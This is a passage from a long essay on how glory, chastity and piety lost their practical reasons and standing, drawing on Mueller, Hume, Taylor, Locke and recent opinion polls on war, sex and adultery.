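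This was premature as a description of Europe in 1814. France invaded Algeria in 1830, and enormous crowds gathered in Paris in 1840 for the return of Napoleon's remains. The economic argument was also open to challenge, since Germany took Alsace, part of Lorraine and five billion francs after defeating France in 1871. *Big War Remains Possible* adds that nothing fundamental prevents a modern victor from demanding tribute or taking slaves, and that the worst periods of war so far have involved battles over ideology, which people have certainly not given up.

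Even if Constant was right about the cost of war, people could seek less glory and still admire it as much as ever, as a man with a weak heart may give up climbing but still admire climbers. Charles Taylor's *Sources of the Self* (1989) describes a deeper change, in which people came to rank work, marriage and family above glory. Taylor calls this the affirmation of ordinary life. For Aristotle, these activities only supported the good life, which consisted of politics and contemplation. The Protestant reformers denied that monks lived a higher kind of life and taught that a farmer or a mother could serve God fully by doing everyday work in the right spirit. Later generations often dropped the religious reason but still believed that most of what matters happens in ordinary life. On this view, a warrior who burns farms and kills fathers destroys greater goods for the sake of a lesser one,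 whereas the older ranking placed his glory above them.

Taylor's evidence is mostly what philosophers, preachers and novelists wrote, and he doesn't claim that everyone agreed with them. Peasants may always have valued their farms above their lord's reputation. The change was at least partly in whose ranking of these goods got into books.

### Mueller and the First World War

In *Retreat from Doomsday* (1989), the political scientist John Mueller argues that major war, meaning war among developed countries, lost its respectability as dueling and slavery had. All three remained possible, and slavery could still make money. He thinks people abandoned them because they came to find them repulsive. The French and Germans no longer even consider war with each other, just as two quarreling aristocrats no longer consider a duel. According to *America and Russia* (1989), a Los Angeles Times review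 of the book, Mueller traces the change back centuries, to when lesser powers such as Holland, Sweden and Switzerland concluded that war was stupid and futile.

The First World War was the turning point for the great powers. Before 1914, Mueller says, people in developed countries commonly described war as glorious, holy, manly and redemptive. In an essay for War on the Rocks he adds that they called peace trivial, "bovine" and corrupting, and that after 1918 hardly anyone said such things. That last claim is too strong, since Mussolini wrote in 1932 that war sets a stamp of nobility on peoples who have the courage to face it, and Mueller himself says that Japan had largely missed the lessons of the first war. But Mueller also points out that Hitler kept assuring the German people that he abhorred war, which suggests that Hitler did not expect even them to want one.

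It is less obvious why this war changed people's minds when earlier ones had not. Mueller suggests that the peace movement of the late nineteenth century made the difference. It had already spread the idea that war was immoral and futile, so people had that explanation ready when the war came. As with dueling, an argument that had convinced few people became more persuasive when circumstances changed. Mueller doesn't think that destruction explains the change, because armies had annihilated whole societies before without turning people against war in general. Even so, the deaths of 1914 to 1918 surely did more to change minds than the peace societies, which had failed to stop the war.

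War memorials fit this part of Mueller's case. In 1920 the French brought the coffin of an unidentified soldier to the Arc de Triomphe, which Napoleon had ordered in honor of his army. The British buried their Unknown Warrior in Westminster Abbey on the same day. Achilles had traded his life for a lasting name, but these men received the highest honors their countries could give because they were nameless and could therefore stand for all the other dead.

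Mueller disagrees with Constant about commerce. In *War and Ideas*, a later collection of essays, he says that trade and economic interdependence often seem to be more a result of peace and the growing dislike of war than a cause. He still gives commerce a role, because he thinks countries now get prestige mainly from economic success, which lovers of war used to despise.

The standard objection to Mueller is that the United States and the Soviet Union may have stayed at peace because each could destroy the other with nuclear weapons, whatever their people felt about glory. Mueller replies that neither side ever saw a major war as a sensible way to get what it wanted. Game Theory 101's *Is War Obsolete?* gives a version of his argument based on how destructive war is. Falling from a twenty-story building is worse than falling from a ten-story one, but a rational person avoids both, and another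 world war would have been bad enough without nuclear weapons. This weakens the nuclear explanation, but it makes fear a sufficient reason for peace, and people can fear war without thinking less of glory. The dates favor Mueller, since public praise of war became much rarer after 1918 and there were no nuclear weapons until 1945.

Mueller's evidence includes the long peace among developed countries since 1945, and a later restatement adds that there have been remarkably few international wars of any sort since then. But large wars have always been rare and irregular, so a long gap between them can occur by chance. Aaron Clauset's *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018) analyzed 95 wars between 1823 and 2003 and estimated that the peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it counted as a statistically significant change. This is a serious objection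 to the claim that war is disappearing, but it has less bearing on the standing of glory, since people can go on fighting wars they find disgusting.

Mueller's thesis is also hard to test. He attributes the Second World War in Europe largely to Hitler and allows that another leader like him could start a major war. Charles William Maynes, in a skeptical review titled *Retreat From Doomsday*, summarizes this as the claim that Woodrow Wilson would have been right "except for one man". E-International Relations' *Why is John Mueller Always Right?* objects that no event could refute such a theory. Mueller's defenders can blame Vladimir Putin for Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, but the theory explains less each time they attribute a large European war to one man. The Russian government ordered news media not to call the invasion a war while it celebrated its soldiers as heroes.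 It evidently thought that heroism would still appeal to Russians but that the word "war" would not.

### Who says they would fight

Since the early 1980s, the World Values Survey and the European Values Study have asked people in many countries whether they would be willing to fight for their country in another war. In *Declining willingness to fight for one's country*, Puranen, Inglehart and Welzel (2015) used three decades of opinion data covering 90 percent of the world's population and found a decline in most societies. They attribute it to rising life opportunities, since people who are safer, richer and freer to choose how to live have more to lose by dying. A summary by the War Prevention Initiative reports that people in societies with many such opportunities are also far more accepting of divorce, abortion and homosexuality, so the decline seems to be part of a wider change in values.

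Willingness to fight did not decline steadily. In Germany, between 45 and 50 percent said they would fight for their country in the 1980s and 1990s, 34 percent in 2006 and just over 50 percent in 2017 and 2018. In Slovenia the figure fell from 95 percent in 1992 to 63 percent in 2011, then rose to 80 percent by 2017. Neither country had become poorer in a way that would explain the recovery. Clingendael Spectator's *Who are willing to fight for their country, and why?* notes that later research has qualified some academics' view of the earlier fall as a shift toward "post-heroic societies". People are more willing to fight when there has been armed conflict near their country in the past decade, so their answers depend partly on how likely an attack seems.

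Polls since 2022 confirm that willingness to fight differs widely between countries. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Would You Fight For Your Country?* (2026) describes a survey of more than 31,000 people in every NATO country, carried out in September and October 2025. In Turkey 88 percent said they would fight, compared with 66 percent in Sweden, 64 percent in Finland, 37 percent in the United States, 27 percent in Germany and 25 percent in Italy. Nearness to Russia does not fully explain the differences, since the figure was 52 percent in Lithuania and 37 percent in Latvia. The institute notes that the views of Russian speakers have traditionally lowered the figures in Latvia and Estonia.

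The newest global figures are lower. *A world more afraid* (Aris, 2026) reports on the Democracy Perception Index, which surveyed 94,146 people in 98 countries in March and April 2026. The share willing to fight was 45 percent, down from 53 percent a year earlier, with the largest falls in Vietnam, Malaysia, India, Libya and Zambia. The share rose in Norway, Denmark, Sweden and Moldova. People's deepest values rarely change that much in a year, so most of the drop probably reflects the news or the way the survey was done. In authoritarian countries 50 percent were willing, compared with 41 percent in democracies, but people under authoritarian governments may not feel free to answer no.

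Survey answers about willingness to fight depend as much on the question's wording as on the country. In the NATO survey, 49 percent of Poles said they would fight. OBOZ.UA's *Большинство поляков не готовы жертвовать ради Родины* ("Most Poles are not ready to make sacrifices for their homeland") reports a 2026 study by the Polish pollster IBRiS in which 44 percent were ready to defend the country if war broke out, but only 15 percent were ready to take up arms and go into combat, half as many as in 2023. In Britain, the pollster Ipsos found in autumn 2026 that 48 percent would not fight under any circumstances and 36 percent would under some. Quinn's *Half of Brits would not fight for UK under any circumstances* quotes a defense analyst's warning that what people say in peacetime may poorly predict what they would do in an emergency.

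None of these questions is about glory. Democracy Without Borders describes the 2026 index as measuring willingness to fight "if attacked", and a person who thinks war is entirely a disaster can still say yes to that. Sweden has not fought a war since 1814, yet Swedes are among the people in NATO most willing to fight. The Foreign Policy Research Institute attributes this to a wish to preserve their way of life, together with the threat from Russia. In Taylor's terms, Swedes would be fighting for ordinary life. That makes fighting an instrumental good, and a very important one if the threat is real, but it does not restore glory as a final good.

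A soldier can want both to defend his country and to win glory. Hector is defending his city, and when he knows that Achilles will kill him, he hopes to do something first that later generations will hear about. Since 2018, the official greeting of the Ukrainian armed forces has been "Glory to Ukraine", answered with "Glory to the heroes". Glory has kept more of its standing where people earn it by defending their country, and few European politicians would now offer it to voters as a reason to invade another country.

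### James's substitute for war

The American philosopher William James wanted to end war, but in *The Moral Equivalent of War* (1910) he argues that other pacifists had underestimated what people would lose without it. Hardly any American, North or South, he says, would vote to replace the Civil War in history with a peaceful transition, because its memories have become a sacred possession, yet hardly any would agree to start another such war to gain a similar possession. James thinks people who feel both ways will not give up their military ideals until someone offers them a better substitute.

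James thought the martial virtues were "absolute and permanent human goods", even though people had first acquired them through war. He listed them as intrepidity, contempt of softness, surrender of private interest and obedience to command. He proposed conscripting all young men for some years into an army that would fight nature instead of other people. They would work in coal mines and foundries, on freight trains and on fishing fleets in December, and they would wash dishes and windows. Rich young men would learn how much hard and painful work their comfort depended on, and all of them would come home tougher and prouder, having paid what he called their blood-tax.

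Bixler (2011), in *Two Questions Raised by William James's Essay*, points out that James argues for keeping the martial virtues both because they are worthwhile in themselves and because they would be difficult to get rid of. The second reason would justify finding a harmless outlet even for a vice. The first is harder to accept for all the martial virtues. Courage is admirable in almost anyone, but the value of obedience depends on the commands, and soldiers have surrendered their private interests to some terrible causes.

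James's plan would also save the virtues but not the glory. A young man back from the December fishing fleet has shown that he is hardy, and his neighbors may respect him for it, but he will not be remembered for it after he dies. Achilles could not have accepted that, but James could, because he cared about what war did for character.

*The Military Spirit and Pragmatism*, the Spectator's reply to James, doubted that war would ever end, saying that people should expect this only if they also expected an end to crime and to sincere disagreements of principle. James believed that war would continue until some other discipline could replace it. The nearest thing to his scheme in the United States was the Civilian Conservation Corps, which from 1933 sent unemployed young men to plant trees and build roads in forests and parks. They were volunteers, and most needed the wages. Congress stopped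 funding the Corps in 1942, after the United States entered the Second World War.

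## Chastity: a good whose practical reasons weakened

David Hume thought chastity arose to persuade men to support their children, and he noticed that people demanded it even where it no longer served that purpose. If he was right about its origin, people should have cared less about chastity once contraception became reliable. Attitudes to sex before marriage fit this prediction well, but Americans condemn adultery more than they did fifty years ago.

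### Hume on fathers and shame

In the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume treats chastity as an artificial virtue, one that people approve of because it is part of a useful social convention.

1. Human children are helpless for years, so they need two parents who stay together for a long time.
2. Men will put up with the work and expense only if they believe that the children are their own.
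3. A woman knows that a child is hers, but a man can be mistaken.
4. The law cannot give men enough security by punishing unfaithful wives, because courts need proof and adultery rarely leaves any.
5. The loss of her reputation can deter a wife where the law cannot, since neighbors act on rumors and guesses that no court would accept.
6. Even this is not enough, because the temptation is strong and a woman may expect to keep an affair secret. Girls therefore have to learn early to shrink from anything that might lead to one.

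So people attach more shame to a wife's infidelity than its injustice alone would explain. Hume doesn't suppose that anyone planned this. Men who want faithful wives naturally condemn unfaithful ones, and everyone else goes along with them.

People then extended the rule to cases its reason didn't cover. A woman past childbearing can't deceive anyone about paternity, yet people held her to the same standard as a young woman, and even debauched bachelors were shocked by immodesty. Hume, in *Of Political Society*, attributes this partly to the imagination, which does not easily make exceptions. He adds that if older women were exempt, their example would lead younger women to look forward to the same freedom and take the duty less seriously. He thinks men also have a duty of chastity, but a weaker one, because society has less at stake in it.

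Societies in which fathers matter less offer a rough test of Hume's account. Among the Mosuo of southwestern China, women traditionally raise their children with their brothers' help and can take lovers without marrying them, as Hume would have expected. But when he works out what men need before they will support children, he doesn't ask whether women would accept those terms. His fifth step also allows gossip to ruin a woman who has done nothing wrong, a harm he doesn't consider.

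Christian teachers had a reason for chastity that did not depend on identifying fathers. Paul told the Corinthians that a husband's body belongs to his wife just as hers belongs to him. Around the year 400, Jerome complained that Roman law left men free to use brothels and slave girls, and he insisted that Christianity forbade men whatever it forbade women. For Aquinas, chastity was a part of temperance, so an old man or a childless widow could have it or lack it like anyone else. Celibacy shows the difference most clearly, since a monk has no wife or children to support. Hume dismissed it as one of the "monkish virtues". Contraception weakens Hume's reason for chastity but does not affect the Christian one.

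### The price of shame

*From Shame to Game in One Hundred Years* (Fernández-Villaverde, Greenwood and Guner, 2014) presents an economic model of a related argument. Hume worried about husbands who might be raising another man's child, whereas the model is about unmarried mothers whose children have no father to support them. By the paper's figures, 6 percent of American women in 1900 had had sex before marriage by the age of 19, compared with 75 percent about a century later. Approval came later than the behavior. In 1968, only 15 percent of women thought premarital sex was not wrong or only sometimes wrong, although about 40 percent of 19-year-olds had had it. By 1983, the figures were 45 and 73 percent.

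The model begins with a teenage girl who weighs the pleasure of sex against the risk of a pregnancy. She has sex if

*b* > *p* × (*S* − *F* + *C*)

where *b* is her enjoyment, *p* is the chance that she becomes pregnant, *S* is the shame she would feel at having a child outside marriage, *F* is the relief from shame she gets from knowing that her friends are having sex too, and *C* is the damage to her future, through lower earnings and a less desirable husband. Better contraception lowers *p*, so more girls decide that the risk is worth taking.

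Her parents have acted before she decides. They care how well she will live as an adult but give no weight to her enjoyment, and they can increase *S* by spending time and effort on teaching her to be ashamed. They keep going until a little more effort would cost them as much as it gained:

*p*² × *n* × *m* × *D* = *k*

Here *D* is the parents' own loss if she has a child outside marriage, *m* is the shame that a little more effort adds, *n* measures how many girls are undecided enough for that added shame to change their minds, and *k* is how burdensome the effort is. The chance of pregnancy is squared because it affects both the parents' risk of the loss and the girl's worry about shame, which she feels only if she has a baby. The economists estimate that a sexually active girl had a 45 percent chance of becoming pregnant in her teens in 1900 and a 20 percent chance in 2000. Squaring those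 numbers gives about 0.20 and 0.04, so if nothing else had changed, the same effort at shaming would have done parents only a fifth as much good in 2000 as in 1900.

Safer sex also left more girls close to undecided about having it, which made shaming more effective. In the simulation, this offsets parents' weaker reasons for shaming until the 1980s, when their efforts fall sharply. A steady improvement in contraception can produce what looks like a sudden change of moral opinion. The pill contributed little to this among teenagers. The share of them using any contraception doubled from 40 to 80 percent, and the methods became more reliable.

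Churches and governments had their own reason to shame unmarried mothers, because they often had to support the children. An English statute of 1610 sent a "lewd woman" to a house of correction for a year if her child was likely to cost the parish money. In eighteenth-century Ireland, some parishes paid women known as "lifters" to collect abandoned babies and leave them in the next parish. American colonial courts were severe even where money was not obviously the issue. In Essex County, Massachusetts, 53 percent of all criminal cases between 1700 and 1785 were against people accused of fornication or married couples whose child was born before the wedding.

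In France, the law changed the consequences of sex outside marriage. The Civil Code of 1804 stopped the authorities from asking who a child's father was, and at about the same time hospitals had to begin accepting abandoned children. In 1816 about 40 percent of births in Paris were outside marriage, though many of the mothers had come from elsewhere to hide a pregnancy. This supports the general idea that sexual behavior responds to its consequences, but contraception played no part in this case.

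In the simulation, the share of girls who have premarital sex rises from 26 percent in 1900 to 64 percent in 2000. The 2000 figure is weak evidence for the model, because the economists chose its settings to match the United States around that year. The 1900 figure is a better test, and it is more than four times the real figure of 6 percent. Adding a church and state that put pressure on parents lowers it to 17 percent, which is still much too high. The economists also calculate that 53 percent of girls would have had premarital sex by 2000 even if parents had kept up their old efforts. So in the model, most of the rise comes directly from safer sex, and the decline of shame adds to it.

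Men hardly appear in the model. The economists assume that men can walk away from a pregnancy, and so take for granted the inequality that critics of the double standard wanted to end. They also chose equations in which rising incomes have no effect on sexual behavior, so the model can't be used to test whether prosperity mattered. They wonder why people gave up sexual prohibitions so quickly when religious rules about food have lasted. They suggest that the desire for sex gives people a stronger motive to break the rules, and that contraception made it easier to do so in private.

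### England's earlier sexual revolution

The historian Faramerz Dabhoiwala argues in *The Origins of Sex* (2012) that England had a sexual revolution between about 1660 and 1800, long before contraception was reliable. English courts had punished adultery and fornication for centuries, and in 1650 Parliament made adultery a capital crime, though juries rarely convicted anyone. By the middle of the eighteenth century the authorities had largely stopped prosecuting men and women for consensual sex outside marriage. One reason was that London had grown too large for neighbors and parish officers to watch everyone. Volunteers formed societies to bring prosecutions, but these had lost most of their support by the late 1730s. Arguments for religious toleration also contributed, because once people accepted that the state should not force anyone's conscience about worship, some asked why it should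 do so about sex.

Behavior changed as well. According to Dabhoiwala, about 1 percent of English births were illegitimate in 1650, but by 1800 about a quarter of first-born children were, and nearly 40 percent of brides were pregnant. These figures show that premarital sex could increase greatly without better contraception. They don't show that people approved of casual sex, since many of these couples had probably expected to marry.

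The new freedom belonged mostly to men with money. Sex between men still carried the death penalty, and a respectable woman had as much to lose as ever. It seems likely that toleration and city life first took chastity out of the criminal courts, and that contraception later removed much of the shame women still faced.

Mary Wollstonecraft attacked this inequality in *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman* (1792). She quotes Jean-Jacques Rousseau as saying that a man who behaves well can ignore what people think of him, but a woman who behaves well has done only half her duty, because her reputation matters as much as her conduct. Hume had explained why people judged women by rumor, and Rousseau recommended that girls be educated for such judgment. Wollstonecraft thought this education would produce only "insipid decency". She wanted men to be chaste too, rather than women to have men's sexual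 freedom, and she thought a man who seduced a woman should have to support her and their children.

In "The Double Standard" (1959), Keith Thomas doubted that concern about paternity was the main reason for the inequality. He traced it to the idea that a woman's sexuality is a man's property and loses value if another man has had her. That would explain why men wanted virgin brides even when pregnancy was not a concern. From 1857 to 1923, English law let a husband divorce his wife for adultery alone, while a wife usually had to prove cruelty, desertion or some other offense as well.

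Hume could reply that the demand for virgin brides is another rule that spread beyond its reason. The two explanations are hard to separate because both predict stricter rules for women. But Hume's account implies that better contraception should weaken those rules, while Thomas's implies that women's legal and economic independence should. Women gained both over the same century, so this difference is hard to test.

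Objections to the double standard could have led to strict rules for everyone. In 1913 the suffragette Christabel Pankhurst campaigned for "Votes for Women and Chastity for Men", but only the first demand was met. The case for equal treatment does not explain why the permissive rule won. Contraception probably did matter there, because it made it much less risky for women to live by the rule men already followed.

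### Premarital sex and adultery in the polls

Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* reports that in a May 2026 poll, 65 percent of Americans called sex between unmarried people morally acceptable, and 58 percent said the same about having a baby outside marriage. The General Social Survey, which has interviewed Americans since 1972, offers a stricter answer, "not wrong at all". Reason's *Ronald Bailey Probes America's Growing Sexual Permissiveness* reports that 58 percent chose that answer for premarital sex in data that run to 2012, up from less than a third in the early 1970s.

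The trend may have stopped. Baptist Standard's *Gallup poll reveals Americans' views on moral issues* reports that in 2025, 68 percent accepted sex between an unmarried man and woman, 67 percent having a baby outside marriage and 90 percent birth control. Acceptance of birth control fell to 83 percent in 2026. Zeale quotes a Catholic bishop, James Conley, who welcomed the new figures as a sign of sounder moral reasoning, particularly among the young. One year is too short to support that, although Gallup also thinks the move toward permissive views has largely leveled off or reversed in recent years. Americans still accept most of the behaviors on Gallup's list more than they did 25 years ago.

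Disapproval of adultery, by contrast, has grown. In the 2026 poll, 89 percent of Americans called extramarital affairs wrong, and Christianity Daily puts the share who found them acceptable at 7 percent. An earlier Gallup review found that Americans had become more accepting of five of the six behaviors it tracks concerning sex and marriage, all except affairs. In the General Social Survey, the share who think affairs are "always wrong" rose from about 70 percent to just over 80 percent in forty years, Religion News Service reports. Only 5 percent of Americans told the Pew Research Center that adultery was not a moral issue, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *There’s one thing almost all Americans think is wrong* (2026).

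Pew asked the same question in 25 countries in 2025. *Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad* (Evans, Lesage and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least half of adults in every country called affairs unacceptable, with a median of 77 percent. The figure was 92 percent in Indonesia and Turkey, 90 percent in the United States, 55 percent in Germany and 53 percent in France. Pew did not ask about premarital sex in 2025, but its 2013 survey of 40 countries showed that chastity before marriage had kept its standing in much of the world. Nearly everyone in Indonesia, Jordan and Pakistan called premarital sex unacceptable, compared with fewer than one in ten people in France and Germany.

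These polls measure what people condemn. Calling someone chaste praises them as well as describing them, but pollsters don't ask whether it is good to be chaste. Someone who thinks premarital sex is permissible may still admire a couple who wait.

In *Of Political Society*, Hume defined chastity as fidelity to the marriage bed, and that part of chastity has survived while the rest has declined. But his reason for it has weakened. Contraception makes an affair less likely to produce a child, and a DNA test can settle who the father is. If Americans had condemned adultery mainly for Hume's reason, they should have become more tolerant of it.

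People probably condemn affairs now because they break a promise and deceive a spouse. That reason applies equally to husbands and wives. It also helps explain why Americans could become stricter about affairs while accepting divorce, since a person who is free to leave has less excuse for cheating. Younger adults are also somewhat stricter about affairs than older ones. Evans and colleagues found that 85 percent of adults under 40 in Canada called affairs wrong, compared with 73 percent of those 40 and over. If this explanation is right, fidelity has become part of honesty and loyalty, and most of what survives of chastity is no longer a sexual virtue.

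The wording of the survey questions makes it hard to tell whether people object to extramarital sex itself or to the deception. The General Social Survey question, as quoted in Downey's *Sexual morality*, is about a married person having sex with "someone other than the marriage partner", and doesn't specify whether the partner has agreed. Gallup's word "affair" suggests secrecy. A better question would be about couples who openly agree to see other people. The nearest thing in Gallup's poll is polygamy, which need not deceive anyone, yet 77 percent of Americans call it wrong. Some of them may be thinking of wives who had no choice, but others evidently still think that marriage should be exclusive even when nobody is lying.

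### Killing for the family's honor

In Pitt-Rivers's Andalusian town, a family whose women broke the sexual code faced ridicule. In some places, relatives respond with murder. The victim of an honor killing is usually a woman whose family accuses her of disgracing them. She may have had a lover, refused a husband, asked for a divorce or been raped. Appiah discusses Samia Sarwar, a Pakistani woman who wanted to divorce her abusive husband. In 1999 her mother met her at her lawyer's office in Lahore and brought a man who shot Sarwar dead. Pakistan's Senate refused to pass a resolution condemning the murder.

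European law also once made allowances for such killings. Until 1981 an Italian man who killed his wife, daughter or sister on discovering her in an illicit affair could receive as little as three years in prison. A rapist could also escape punishment by marrying his victim, which supposedly restored her honor. Franca Viola, a young Sicilian woman, became famous in 1966 for refusing to marry the man who had kidnapped and raped her, and he went to prison.

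Many people in the countries concerned reject honor killing too. Pew surveyed Muslims in 23 countries for a 2013 report, and Afghanistan and Iraq were the only ones where a majority said that honor killings of women were often or sometimes justified. After the brother of Qandeel Baloch, a Pakistani social media star, killed her in 2016, Pakistan's parliament limited families' power to pardon people who commit honor killings. A court still acquitted him in 2022.

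Someone who values chastity can consistently condemn all of this. Augustine argued in *The City of God* that rape does not take away a woman's chastity, because chastity is a virtue of the mind. A family that kills her for having been raped is protecting its reputation, not her virtue. So honor killing is a strong reason to reject a code under which a family's honor depends on a woman's body, but a weaker reason to reject chastity itself. It still counts somewhat against chastity, because families have a motive to control their daughters wherever people shame women for unchastity. Appiah hopes to use honor against the practice by making the killing itself the disgrace.

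### Anscombe's defense

The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, a convert to Catholicism, published "Contraception and Chastity" in 1972, when the practical reasons for chastity were already much weaker. She thought that chastity was the virtue concerned with sex, as courage is the virtue concerned with danger, and that its value did not depend only on preventing harm. She compared sex with the treatment of the dead. People know not to leave a corpse out for the garbage collectors, even if nobody would suffer from it. Similarly, she thought, people who treat sex as a casual pleasure dishonor their bodies and become shallow.

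Anscombe also argued that contraception changes what kind of act a couple performs. A husband and wife who have sex only on infertile days perform an ordinary act of intercourse that happens to be infertile, while a couple who use contraception intend to make the act itself infertile. If contraception is permissible, she argued, nobody has good grounds for objecting to other kinds of sex that cannot produce children, including sex between people of the same sex.

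She meant this as a reason to reject contraception, but anyone who accepts contraception and agrees with her inference should accept homosexuality as well. In Gallup's 2026 poll, 83 percent of Americans approved of birth control and 62 percent of gay or lesbian relations, so at least 45 percent must approve of both. Bernard Williams and Michael Tanner, who replied to Anscombe in the same year, attacked the distinction between contraception and the use of infertile days, since couples who use either method want sex without a baby and plan for it. Anscombe answered that people can share a further aim and still do different things to achieve it, which is true of honest and dishonest ways of making money. But dishonesty wrongs somebody, and she still had to explain what is wrong with the contraceptive act.

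Alan Goldman's "Plain Sex" (1977) rejects the idea of a special virtue for sex. He defines sexual desire as desire for contact with another person's body and for the pleasure it brings. On his view, sex is wrong when it involves force, deceit or exploitation, which are wrong in any context, and never merely because it is sex. This fits the polls fairly well, since it condemns most affairs and permits most premarital sex. But it has difficulty explaining why most people consider rape a different and graver wrong than other assaults that cause the same physical injury. Goldman can say that rape violates something most people care about intensely, but a defender of Anscombe will ask why they care so much if sex is only a pleasure.

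That is a good question, but its answer need not support chastity. Sex may matter enough to make rape terrible without making casual sex between willing adults a dishonor to either of them. Anscombe's comparison with the dead has the same weakness. Zoroastrians and Tibetan Buddhists have traditionally and reverently left bodies out for vultures.

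## Piety: a good that moved from public duty to private choice

Hume could explain most of the shame around sex without mentioning God, but nobody can explain worship that way. Ancient cities nevertheless had a practical reason to require it. They expected the gods to punish a whole community for one person's offense, so a man's impiety concerned his neighbors as much as a fire in his house would.

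### When impiety endangered the city

Plato sets his dialogue *Euthyphro* outside a court in Athens in 399 BC. Socrates is there because a young man named Meletus has charged him with impiety, and a jury will soon sentence him to death. Euthyphro, who considers himself an expert on the gods, has come to prosecute his own father over the death of a hired laborer. The laborer had killed one of the family's slaves, so Euthyphro's father tied him up, threw him into a ditch and sent a messenger to Athens to ask a diviner what to do with him. The laborer died of cold and hunger before the messenger returned.

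Euthyphro's relatives tell him that a son who prosecutes his father is impious. Euthyphro thinks a killer pollutes anyone who knowingly lives with him, so doing nothing would be impious. The relatives are appealing to what a man owes his parents, while Euthyphro is appealing to what he owes the gods.

Socrates asks Euthyphro what piety is, and Euthyphro answers that it is whatever all the gods love. Socrates then asks whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them. Euthyphro chooses the first answer. But then something other than the gods' love must make the acts pious, and he never says what. He is surer that the right prayers and sacrifices preserve families and cities, and that impiety ruins them.

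Other Athenians acted on the same belief. In 415 BC, shortly before a fleet sailed for Sicily, someone mutilated the statues of Hermes that stood around the city. The Athenians took this as a bad omen for the expedition and a sign of a plot against the democracy, and they executed several suspects. Politics probably played a part in the case against Socrates too, since some of his associates had helped overthrow the democracy a few years before his trial.

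Romans credited their victories to their careful worship of the gods. Cicero tells of an admiral, Publius Claudius, whose sacred chickens refused to eat before a battle, which was a bad omen. He threw them into the sea, saying they could drink instead, and lost most of his fleet. In Virgil's *Aeneid*, Aeneas, whom the poet calls *pius*, escapes from burning Troy with his father on his shoulders and the household gods in his father's hands. After the Goths sacked Rome in 410, pagans blamed the Christians for ending the old sacrifices, and Augustine began *The City of God* to answer them.

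Aquinas ranked the debt to God above the debt to parents, but he did not think religion always cancels what a child owes them. In New Advent's text of the *Summa*, he says that a son must disobey parents who try to turn him away from God, but may not enter a monastery if his parents cannot live without his help. *Of Observance, Considered In Itself, And Of Its Parts* extends the same reasoning to governors, army commanders and professors, who are also owed respect because each has something of a father's responsibility.

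Because worship was a debt, refusing it was an injustice as well as a mistake. Aquinas compared heretics to counterfeiters, whom rulers put to death. He thought corrupting the faith was worse than forging money, since faith gives life to the soul. Yet he held that nobody should force Jews or pagans to become Christians, because people can believe only willingly.

### Doubt, toleration and the "monkish virtues"

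Piety lost this standing through three changes. People doubted that there was a God to serve, they stopped wanting the state to enforce worship, and they came to think that some pious practices harmed those who followed them. Many people accepted one change and resisted the others, though historians often tell the three as one story. In Cicero's *On the Nature of the Gods*, a priest named Cotta criticizes the philosophical arguments for the gods but still insists on performing his ancestors' rites. Martin Luther was devout when he condemned monastic vows.

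John Locke, a Christian, argued for toleration in *A Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689). He wrote that people set up governments to protect their lives, liberty, health and property. They could not have given rulers authority over their souls, because nobody can believe something merely because someone else orders it. Rulers can force a man to attend church but not to believe, and Locke thought worship without belief was useless to God and to the worshipper. Even if force could change minds, rulers disagree about religion, so most of them would force their subjects into the wrong church, and a person's salvation would depend on where he was born.

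Locke applies this to a man who wants to sacrifice a calf. The man may kill his own calf at home, so he may also kill it at a religious meeting. If disease has reduced the herds, the ruler may forbid all slaughter for a time, but then he is making a law about cattle and not about worship.

Jonas Proast, an Oxford clergyman, replied that force can work indirectly, by making people consider arguments they would otherwise ignore. This is a good objection to Locke's claim that force cannot produce belief, since many people whose parents or rulers made them go to church came to believe sincerely. It does not answer Locke's point about rulers who would enforce the wrong religion.

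Under this form of toleration, piety still ranked very high among the goods of life. Locke thought a person's first duty was to seek God's favor, and he refused to tolerate atheists because he thought nothing could bind them to their promises and oaths. Governments were also slow to stop treating impiety as a crime. In 1697 the authorities in Edinburgh hanged Thomas Aikenhead, a student of about twenty, for blasphemy. England and Wales abolished their common-law offense of blasphemy only in 2008.

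Hume went further than Locke, because he judged some pious practices to be bad. In the conclusion (Section 9) of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he says that a personal quality has merit only if it is useful or agreeable to the person who has it or to others. He then lists "celibacy, fasting, penance, mortification, self-denial, humility, silence, solitude" as "monkish virtues" that fail this test. They do not make a man richer, more useful, better company or more able to enjoy himself. Worse, they "stupify the understanding and harden the heart", so he moves them to "the catalogue of vices". He adds that a gloomy enthusiast may become a saint after his death, but few people want his company while he is alive.

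*Hume on Monkish Virtues* (Davie, 1999) questions whether this attack fits the rest of Hume's philosophy. According to *Hume's Remarks About "Monkish Virtues"*, which relies on another scholar's summary, a critic named Lottenbach argued that Hume's theory supports the defenders of these practices just as well. A monk may find silence agreeable, and villagers who pay him to pray for their dead evidently think him useful. The same paper reports the reply that Hume takes his standard from the morality of common life. But monks were an admired part of common life in much of medieval Europe.

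Hume's conclusion therefore depends partly on religious doubt. If God rewards fasting with eternal life, few habits are more useful to the person who has them. Hume excludes this possibility by asking how people judge without "the delusive glosses of superstition and false religion", but a monk would not accept that description of his beliefs.

People have not followed Hume on every item. Many still consider humility a virtue, and Franklin had put both humility and silence on his list. People with no religion now fast to lose weight and pay for silent retreats. That is consistent with Hume's test, since they have found a use for practices he thought useless.

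### How belief became an option

In *A Secular Age* (2007), Charles Taylor asks why not believing in God was almost impossible in western Europe in 1500 but easy for many people by 2000. He says a society can be secular in three senses: its public institutions operate without reference to God, fewer of its people believe and worship, or belief has become one option among several, and often not the easiest to hold. Taylor mainly wants to explain the third. A country with full churches can be secular in this sense if the churchgoers know sensible neighbors who believe something else or nothing.

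Taylor says that most Europeans in 1500 thought spirits, relics and curses could act directly on them. They relied on God to protect them from the harmful ones, so giving up God meant facing demons without help. They also saw this protection as collective. Parishioners walked the boundaries of their parish together to ask a blessing on the crops, and they believed that anyone who stayed away or mocked the ceremony put everyone's harvest at risk. Euthyphro believed something similar about Athens. Later, people came to think that meanings exist only in minds, and a neighbor's unbelief no longer seemed dangerous.

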